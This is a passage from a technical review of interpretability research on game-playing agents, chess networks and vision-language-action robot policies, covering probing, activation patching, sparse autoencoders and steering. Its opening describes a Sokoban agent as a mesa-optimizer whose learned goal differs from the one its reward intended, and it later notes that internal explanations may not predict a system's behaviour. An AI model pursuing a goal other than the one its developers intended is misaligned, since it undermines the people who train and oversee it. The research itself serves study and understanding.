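The agent loses 0.1 of reward with every step, so shorter routes earn more, but its path channels do not represent a route's length. It normally takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends partly on how broadly optimising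 is defined, since the network lets routes compete without adding up each one's value. Either way, they could describe how the agent's preference differs from the one the reward was meant to teach it, which the maze studies never achieved.

The explanation is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and nobody has replaced the network with a hand-built version that plays as well. But they found the same kernels and the same suppression in four other agents trained from different starting points. Their explanation is also based on the weights, which stay the same for every level, whereas many explanations of language models cover only the text that researchers tested.

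An experiment that used AI agents as researchers suggests that this kind of finding is harder to make than identifying a readable concept. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans. The teams had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper, whose results Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings. Over three attempts, the teams rediscovered an average of 75.8% of these findings. They did best on the probing results and worse on how plans form and on interventions, and they failed to find that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends. Newer models may do better, but the order of difficulty is informative because these teams had the right network and could already read concepts much like those Bush and colleagues used.

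### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess is a harder case because a good move can depend on tactics, long-term strategy and many exceptions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. They examined only its neural network, which still plays very well without the engine's search procedure. The network is a transformer, the kind used in language models, with 109 million parameters and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

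To find positions that rules of thumb would not solve, the researchers started with 900,000 online puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move two turns later.

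To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the weaker network's choice. They then patched the activations for one square from the altered board into Leela's run on the original. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the one that had changed and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

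Jenner and colleagues also found how some of this information travels. One attention head in the twelfth layer often connects the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in Leela, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all the head's other 4,095 connections had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the follow-up move. When they blocked these heads from using the follow-up square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

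Finally, a probe trained to predict the follow-up move was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recover an algorithm of the kind Taufeeque and colleagues found. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

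In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz also found evidence that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied greatly between positions.

### Why one network undervalued a checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through a whole network, a newer version of Leela. A single neuron in such a network often responds to several unrelated things because the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features overlap (superposition).

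To separate them, Lin and colleagues trained substitutes for each part of the network. Transcoders replaced the feed-forward layers, which process each square separately, and a similar method replaced the attention layers, which move information between squares. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Only a few of its features are active at a time, so researchers can examine them individually.

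Three chess players looked at the squares where each feature was most active and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. Transcoder features scored an average of 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to check their own descriptions of some features. A feature for "own pawn" matched its rule perfectly. For a feature described as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen, 67% of the squares where it was active fitted the rule, but it was active on only 10% of all the squares that fitted, so its real meaning is probably narrower than its label.

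To explain a move, they switched off each active feature and measured how much the move's probability changed. They used the same method to find which features affect one another. In one position they examined in detail, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to capturing a knight with a pawn.

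Parts of the explanation are convincing. The checkmate works because a white bishop also attacks h7 and no black rook defends the pawn there. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as if a rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

They also found that White's own pawn on g2 made the network less likely to play the checkmate, although the pawn has nothing to do with it. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, about the same as removing the pawn from the board. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overvalued the pawn's role in protecting the queen and shielding the king. They tested two links in this explanation, but each changed the probability of a move by less than four percentage points, far less than the roughly 62-point increase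 they wanted to explain. They had found the feature responsible for the mistake, but most of the path by which it acts remained unexplained.

This method produces a separate explanation for each position. Even within one position, the features for the two most likely moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so understanding one move may reveal little about the alternatives.

### Forgotten puzzles

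Lin and colleagues studied a network that gave too little weight to an immediate win. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of similar failures in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To see what Leela would play after each layer, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into a choice of move, skipping the remaining layers.

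In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's three tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed and the intermediate layers had found the move by luck. Look-ahead was working in much the usual way, though the effects were somewhat smaller than before. The follow-up square was again unusually important, and cutting the same attention connection again had a large effect in more than a tenth of the positions. A probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

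The losses had a pattern. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. They measured this with Stockfish's formulas for concepts such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

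where π(m) is the probability that the layer would give to move m, and c is the concept's value. Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 points and another reduces it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a score of 14 − 15 = −1. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the score rises to 18 − 5 = 13, so this layer leans towards safety. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking, and the later ones increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

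To test whether this causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues made a steering vector from positions in ordinary games and used it to change the activations near the end of the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

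This is good evidence that a preference for safety is part of the cause, but it may not be the whole cause. The vector also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it. It could not have been recovering an earlier layer's answer in those cases, so it must also have made Leela more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzles so often reward a sacrifice. Some of the 71.7% may be due to the same effect. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements the preference.

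Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that Leela's training had rewarded the wrong moves. The network is trained to imitate the results of a search, and when they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. Even the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose in 97% of cases. A preference for safety is probably useful in most games, but in these puzzles it led the network to the wrong move.

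In thousands of positions, Leela finds a checkmate but does not play it. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead and had found the checkmate would therefore predict the wrong move, even though it plays a single game and the description of its look-ahead is correct as far as it goes. Conversely, Li and colleagues' bracket experiment showed that researchers can sometimes predict behaviour without the right causal explanation.

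The Sokoban agent is easier to predict because its plan leads almost directly to its next action. In Leela, look-ahead is one influence among several, so researchers would also have to know the others, and how the network weighs them, to predict its move. Similarly, an assurance that an AI system has a sound reasoning process would not be enough to predict what the system does, because other processes may also influence its behavior.

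The part of a network that runs an algorithm may change with the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a later version of the network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 also takes a skill rating as input and plays like a human of that strength. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much this affected certain tactical moves. As the rating went from 700 to 2500, with the parameters unchanged, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, in a network with eight. A generalist agent also takes instructions as input, so researchers who locate a mechanism under one instruction may need to look for it again under another.

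### What made these results possible

Sokoban and chess have exact rules, so researchers could change one piece and know the new best move. Labels for the probes were also easy to get. Bush and colleagues got them by letting the agent keep playing, and the chess researchers had a huge public collection of solved puzzles and the formulas from the chess engine Stockfish.

The layout of the board helped just as much, because both kinds of network keep separate activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look for information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store this information on the squares involved because its output for a move depends only on the squares where the move starts and ends. A robot's camera image has no equivalent fixed locations, because the same cup can appear anywhere in it.

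Open weights let each group build on earlier work. Sandmann and colleagues used the same network and code as Jenner and colleagues, so they could repeat the earlier tests on positions where the network fails. Jenner and colleagues needed a weaker Leela network to select their puzzles. These advantages explain some of the progress on narrow agents, and not all of them depend on an agent having only one task.

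### Has anyone recovered an algorithm from a multi-task agent?

Nobody appears to have traced an algorithm through the weights of a multi-task reinforcement-learning agent, at least not in as much detail as Taufeeque and colleagues did for their agent. The closest results come from small networks trained by supervised learning.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 simple tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it and then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. An extra input identifies the task. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Tasks that require memory of a direction shared a ring of these patterns, and the network's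 position on the ring stored the direction. Disabling a group of units that implements one shared mechanism impaired performance on the tasks that rely on it.

In this case, having many tasks may have made the network easier to explain, because one mechanism explained part of several tasks. Much larger networks also shared mechanisms across tasks, so the sharing was not due to a lack of space. But the main network had only 256 units and received 20 numbers at a time, and the tasks were designed to have a lot in common.

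Fang and Rajan (2025) studied something closer to a generalist agent in *From Memories to Maps*. They trained a three-layer transformer to find a reward in mazes it had never seen. It receives a record of someone else's exploration of the maze and must then choose the best action from a given square, without any change to its parameters. In open grids, it seems to work out where each square is on a map, calculate the angle to the reward and move in that direction. In branching mazes, it seems to mark the steps on the route to the reward as it processes the record, and later check whether its current position is on that route. If not, it goes back towards the entrance.

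Fang and Rajan proposed an unexpected algorithm. They found that the network could choose correctly without consulting its memories of the squares between its position and the reward, which conventional route planning would require. They supported each step of the algorithm with probes and by blocking attention to particular memories. However, they did not trace the steps through the weights, and they analysed separately trained networks for grids and branching mazes, so each network had to solve only variations of one kind of problem.

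For large general networks, the nearest evidence comes from language models that write text without acting in an environment. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a later word that a probe can detect from information that affects what the model writes, and requires activation patching to establish the latter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies a similar causal standard to five models from the Qwen-3 family. In one task, a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", so it must already represent the noun. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently on such tasks. Choosing an article one word ahead takes much less planning than solving a Sokoban level, yet the models that do it reliably have over a hundred times as many parameters as the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

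## Interventions on generalist robot policies

Mini and colleagues redirected a mouse by changing the activations of a network that had learned a single task. Since 2025, researchers have tried similar experiments on VLAs, which perform many tasks and have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters. Most VLAs were trained by imitation, however, so these experiments show more about whether such methods work on generalist agents than about whether they work on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

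### How a VLA turns an instruction into a movement

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training a pretrained vision-language model to copy recordings of skilled robot control. For each recorded moment, the model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and training adjusts its parameters to bring its output closer to the recorded movement. Most VLAs then need more training on a particular robot and a small set of tasks before they perform well.

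In most of the experiments, the policy outputs seven numbers per time step: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, produces these numbers one after another and picks each from 256 levels, much as a language model picks words. In π0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, draws on PaliGemma's activations at each of its 18 layers. Using a method called flow matching, the action expert refines random numbers into a chunk of 50 movements in ten steps. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and repeats the process.

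Much of the research uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It includes four sets of ten tasks. In the Goal set, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. In the Object set, the robot moves a different object in each task, and it can often work out the task from the scene alone.

### Clamping neurons for "slow" and "low"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues made the first attempt to steer VLAs from the inside, in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*. They worked with the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

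FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is neuron i's activation on input x, and wᵢ is that neuron's fixed vector. To label a neuron, they treated wᵢ as if it were the network's final output and checked which words it made most likely. For one neuron, these included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". They then clamped a group of neurons with related labels, holding their activations at a chosen value whatever the input.

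When groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA were clamped during ten long LIBERO tasks in simulation, the gripper moved 27.7% further on average with a "fast" group than with a "slow" group, and 148.5% further in the most extreme setting. But the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the difference was negligible or slightly reversed. These figures compare the two groups only with each other, so they don't show whether the "fast" neurons speed the robot up or the "slow" ones slow it down.

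The effect of intervening on neurons also depended on which layers they came from. A group labelled "up" shifted the gripper by an average of 0.098 units when its neurons came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from the later half, and 0.007 when they came from the earlier half.

Häon and colleagues also trained π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter relative of π0.5, to move soft toys with a physical UR5 robot arm. The training recordings varied in how high or how fast the arm carried the toy, but the instructions never mentioned height or speed. Clamping six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and clamping six "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Clamping six random neurons made little difference, and adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction worked less well than clamping the matching neurons. This is reasonable evidence that the labels capture something the robot uses, although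 three of the six "slow" neurons were related to "safe" instead.

The "high" and "fast" groups, by contrast, had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the network may already represent its normal movements as high and fast. The cheese vector also worked in only one direction. In the speed test, the researchers compared the movements the network would have produced under each change, but the arm carried out only the unmodified ones, so it's unclear how well a slowed robot would perform.

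### Correcting a feature only as much as necessary

Clamping applies the same push even if the robot is already moving slowly. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined linear probes with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a target. If the probe's reading is w · h + b, the smallest change to the activations h that moves it to a target c is

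h′ = h + [(c − w · h − b) / ‖w‖²] w

Suppose w is (3, 4), the current reading is 2 and the target is 7. The formula adds 5/25 of w, or (0.6, 0.8), which raises the reading from 2 to 7. If the reading is already 7, the formula adds nothing.

Buurmeijer and colleagues found that interventions of this kind could reliably steer π0.5 while it kept performing its tasks. Their probes read movement-related features accurately in π0.5 but poorly in OpenVLA. Both policies perform many tasks, so generality can't explain the difference, which most likely comes from their design.

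Other evidence makes OpenVLA seem more readable. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, describe an earlier study in which linear probes read object positions and actions from most of OpenVLA's layers with over 90% accuracy. How readable a policy seems may therefore depend on which features researchers look for and how they score the probes.

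### General and memorized features

Probes and labelled neurons require someone to choose a concept first. To find features without doing this, Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. One version was fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a more varied collection of robot recordings with 1,545 tasks. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable.

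But a feature can be interpretable and still represent nothing more than one scene in one recording. Swann and colleagues therefore distinguished general features, such as one that is active whenever the robot grasps something, from memorized features, which respond to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to sort the rest. For LIBERO it was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

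where σ turns any number into a probability. In the episodes where a feature is active, o is the average number of times it switches on, a is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the episode that each activation lasts. The remaining term, c, is the fraction of all episodes in which the feature is active.

This method classified 97.4% of features in the LIBERO version of π0.5 as memorized, compared with 89.2% in the DROID version and 99.6% in OpenVLA. These figures probably overstate memorization. For example, a feature that switches on once per episode, when the robot completes its task, has o = 1 and c = 1. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the formula gives it only a 43% chance of being general, so it counts as memorized even though it responds to the same event in every episode.

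Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some general features are misclassified, and recommend comparing models instead of relying on the percentages themselves. These comparisons are also imperfect, because Swann and colleagues fitted a separate formula for DROID. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used their four measures and three others to compare VLAs with robot policies that also predict future images.

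The steering results are easier to interpret. One general feature was active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Another was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the expected effect in all three tasks they tried, but Swann and colleagues describe the robot's behavior without giving success rates.

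### Features that matter for grasping, or for everything

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from the robot's movements instead of the features. They picked out moments when the gripper's path changed, grouped similar moments into events, such as grasps and releases, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell at those events. They then set one feature at a time to zero.

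In OpenVLA's last layer, this reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while zeroing random features left it at 68.7%. In PaliGemma, the part of π0.5 that processes the images and the instruction, success stayed above 94%. But in π0.5's action expert, zeroing a single event feature cut success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random features there left it at 73.0% to 95.7%.

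A drop to zero is weak evidence of what the feature represents. Zeroing features chosen only for being very active did just as much damage. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, zeroing a feature also harmed other tasks about as much as the ones Jin and colleagues had used to select it. The robot needs these features for movement in general, so the experiment does not show that any of them represents a grasp.

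Scaling features was more revealing than removing them. Jin and colleagues tested six features on each of two bowl-lifting tasks. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher in the first task, and another raised it 7.2 cm higher in the second, and the robot succeeded in all 50 trials. However, they had chosen the first feature at random, so finding a feature that controls height did not require linking features to events. On a physical robot told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer left the gripper further from the correct colour. Jin and colleagues do not claim that they could reliably control which colour the robot approached this way.

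### Injecting one task's activations into another

During training, these robots, like the maze agent, usually encountered each object in the same position. So a feature that seems to mean "go to the bowl" might instead mean "go to the place where the bowl usually is". In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by replacing a large part of the computation at once.

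They recorded a robot's activations while it performed task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction for task B and, at every time step t, replaced its activations with the recorded ones:

h(B, t) ← h(A, t)

Activation injection is activation patching over a whole episode. In π0.5, it replaced the activations of the action expert's last two layers for all 50 movements in each chunk. The study applied versions of the method to five VLAs and to ACT, a small policy without language, and ran more than 420,000 episodes across all its experiments.

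To decide which task the robot was performing, they compared its movements with those from ordinary runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, so Δ is positive when the robot moves more like it would in task A. The override rate is how often Δ is positive. Grant and colleagues treat any Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 as a tie and exclude ties from the main override rate. For example, cosines of 0.80 and 0.30 give a Δ of 0.50, which counts as a win for task A, while cosines of 0.62 and 0.60 give a tie. A second version of the rate includes every step and counts any Δ above zero.

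| Policy | Parameters | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | About 1 billion | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of choosing among 256 levels. The table omits ACT because the injection changed none of its actions, which also makes ACT a poor control.

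These rates are not directly comparable. For X-VLA and GR00T, the rates with ties use the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's full output. Only 5.6% of GR00T's steps were ties by that measure, so the drop in its rate from 57.0% to 6.7% must come mostly from the change of measure. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines 78.6% when Grant and colleagues injected activations into its action expert with 25.6% when they injected them into its vision-language model. A rate near 50% means little by itself, because injecting random activations of the same size into π0.5 gave 45.5%. The results for π0.5 are by far the clearest, and those for OpenVLA-OFT are fairly strong.

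Grant and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm, after training it on 335 recordings of seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm tried to stack blocks in all 26 runs, despite an instruction to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task and gave the block-stacking instruction, the arm followed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never performed the wrong task without injection, and did so once in 48 runs with random activations.

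Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there, and released.

### Does the policy replay movements tied to coordinates?

Grant and colleagues concluded that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. When the object was in a new place, the arm still went to the old coordinates after the activations were injected. They reasoned that activations representing the object would have led the arm to its new place, so these must represent a movement to the old coordinates.

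For π0.5, this conclusion does not follow, because they made the replacement too late in the network. After the action expert's last layer, only a simple conversion into movements remains, so what the cameras see can no longer affect the output. Recorded activations will therefore produce the recorded movements whatever those activations represent. Grant and colleagues' own formula for the output during injection makes this clear:

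output = a(A) + ε(B) − ε(A)

Here a(A) is the recorded movement, and the ε terms are the random numbers that flow matching starts from in each run. The current scene does not appear in the formula. When Grant and colleagues reused the random numbers, as they did on the physical arm, the output matched the recorded movement exactly.

An arm playing back a recording would also go to the old position in 50 of 50 runs, even if the policy normally finds objects by sight. Without injection, the same policy did reach for the object in its new position. Playback would also explain why the override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 when π0.5 was trained on a tenth of the data.

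Injecting at partial strength is a better test because the current scene can still influence the movement. When Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and current activations equally, π0.5 followed the recorded task in 34 of 35 episodes. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix, it did so in only four, though it also completed its assigned task less often. The current scene could not correct the policy's behaviour under the stronger injection, but this does not show that the policy ignores the scene without an injection.

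The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the robot repeats a movement. It was still 87.0% when Grant and colleagues injected the recorded steps in random order, although a shuffled recording is no longer the original movement. They also compared the shapes of whole paths. The shapes were closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes in the Goal set but only 45.8% in the set of long tasks, perhaps because injection often cut those episodes short.

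The policies' behavior without injection is better evidence that they depend on position. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when the objects were in unfamiliar positions. In one long task, π0.5 failed on 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded on 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of them and 20 of the 25 on the other. A policy that located objects equally well everywhere would not fail like this. These results are consistent with memorized movements, but also with a policy that looks for the object and misjudges where it is.

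### Following an instruction or choosing a familiar task

A robot that replays movements might still use the instruction to choose which one to replay. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% in the Goal set and from 91.0% to 31.6% in the Object set. So π0.5 does use instructions, especially when the scene does not identify the task, as in the Goal set.

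π0.5 does not seem to use the exact meaning of its instructions. When told not to do a task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing the name of the object had no detectable effect on where the arm finished. Yet probes on the later layers of every vision-language-action model (VLA) could tell the kinds of instruction apart with over 99% accuracy. As is familiar from other networks, information can be present without affecting behaviour. The results also fit Shi and colleagues' finding that VLAs often ignore small changes in wording.

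Grant and colleagues also looked for the activations that encode the choice of task, using an experiment that avoids the problem with their injections. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and measured how the resulting activations differed from those produced by the real instruction. They then added this difference to the activations in the part of the network that processes language, so the robot still had to use what it saw to determine its movements.

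| Successful episodes | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, difference added | 113 of 150 | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler, random change of the same size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

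In π0.5, adding the same vector at every position in the instruction was enough. The other policies needed a different vector for each position, except OpenVLA-OFT, where neither method worked. Differences taken from another task almost never made the robot do the right task, so the effect depends on the specific task, not just on making the robot active.

This experiment is the closest VLA counterpart to the steering of the maze agent, because its intervention, like the cheese vector, comes from comparing two inputs and affects where the agent goes. It also has better controls than most of the maze experiments. But the vectors came from the same scene and from tasks the robot already knew, and Grant and colleagues did not test them against a competing instruction.

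Researchers could also use this method to settle whether the policy locates objects or moves to memorized coordinates. If they added the vector for "put the bowl on the plate" and moved the bowl, the arm would have to either find the bowl or go to where the bowl usually sits, because the vector would not contain a recording of the movement.

### SAEs that look accurate but stop the robot

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how closely it reconstructs the original activations, but a robot policy can fail completely even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect. Jin and colleagues' SAE for layer 16 of OpenVLA captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet when they replaced the activations with the reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA chooses each number it outputs from 256 levels, so a small error can change its choice, and the errors add up over an episode.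 The robot often stopped moving, after which the camera images stayed the same and it remained stuck. π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried.

Grant and colleagues found that SAEs can also fail when trained on averaged activations. π0.5's action expert has separate activations for each of the 50 movements in a chunk. The researchers trained some SAEs on each movement's activations and others on the average across the chunk. With the SAEs trained on averages, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation.

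As a simplified example, suppose one activation is 1 for the first movement, when the arm approaches a cup, and 3 for the last, when it closes the gripper. The average is 2. An SAE can reconstruct that average perfectly, but replacing both values with 2 removes the difference that the network used to distinguish approaching from grasping.

| Policy | No SAE | SAE for each movement | SAE for the average |
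|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging was harmless in SmolVLA and GR00T, and in X-VLA it worked better than treating each movement separately. Grant and colleagues suggest that activations in these three policies differ less from one movement to the next. The damage also depends on how researchers reinsert the reconstruction. In one test of OpenVLA-OFT with averaging, the success rate rose from 0% to 73.3% when they used the reconstruction to correct the original activations instead of replacing them. They report no such test for π0.5.

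When Jin and colleagues edit features, they avoid much of the problem by adding only the resulting change in the SAE's reconstruction to the original activations. This preserves everything the SAE failed to capture. But an SAE that misses something important may still misrepresent what the network computes, so researchers need to run the robot with the reconstruction replacing the original activations before they trust the SAE's features. These failures all come from the way a policy outputs its movements, not from having many tasks, so a robot trained on a single task could have the same problems.

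### How these results compare with the maze agent, and whether the policies are general

Simple changes to activations can steer VLAs as well as the maze agent, so this kind of steering is possible even in models with billions of parameters that perform many tasks. Grant and colleagues report that Buurmeijer's method and a later version of Swann's could both influence which object a real robot running π0.5 chose.

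The control is less precise, though. Researchers can make a VLA lift a bowl a few centimetres higher or choose one of ten familiar tasks, but in these studies they did not send the arm to a chosen place by changing a single activation, as Mini and colleagues often could with the mouse. Many of the VLA results also come from a few selected features, and researchers know less about what those features represent than about the cheese channels.

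It is also debatable how general these policies are. π0.5 performs dozens of LIBERO tasks but often fails when someone moves the objects. An agent could pass a test of many tasks in fixed scenes by storing a separate movement for each task, but it would not be general in Zhu's sense, which also requires many environments. In XLand, by contrast, the worlds keep changing.

The final stage of training may be partly responsible. The π0.5 that Grant and colleagues tested on the UR10e was first trained on a great variety of robot data, and then on 335 recordings of seven tasks. Swann and colleagues found slight signs that such narrow training makes features less general. The typical probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000, and it was 0.206 in a version trained with a method that protects the vision-language model from such changes.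 These differences are tiny, but researchers have mostly examined generalist models after narrowing them to a small set of tasks, and the original models may work differently inside.

Imitation could also encourage a policy to memorize movements, because it trains the policy to match the recording whether or not the robot has located the object. Some developers now train VLAs further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task. Grant and colleagues mention two such models, SimpleVLA-RL and π*0.6, but did not examine either. Repeating the steering and moved-object tests on one VLA before and after this training would show what reinforcement learning changes when the network's design and size stay the same.

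## Interpreting agents built on language models

The most capable generalist agents of 2026 are language models rather than robot policies. Developers have trained these models further by reinforcement learning and connected them to tools. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes one such agent, a Google model that repairs software, does financial research and drafts legal documents. The model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens while working on one problem.

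These agents can handle a wide range of tasks because they are pretrained on text before they are trained with reinforcement learning. The text covers almost every subject that people write about, so users can specify a new task in words, without recordings of anyone doing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. In Zhu's notation, the prompt supplies the task g, and the history h is everything the agent has read and written so far.

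Generalist agents are therefore among the most closely examined neural networks if every study of a language model counts, but most of those studies explain one response to one fixed input. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that earlier work on how language models make a series of decisions used toy environments or static settings. Very few studies examine the internals of a language model while it acts, receives the result and acts again.

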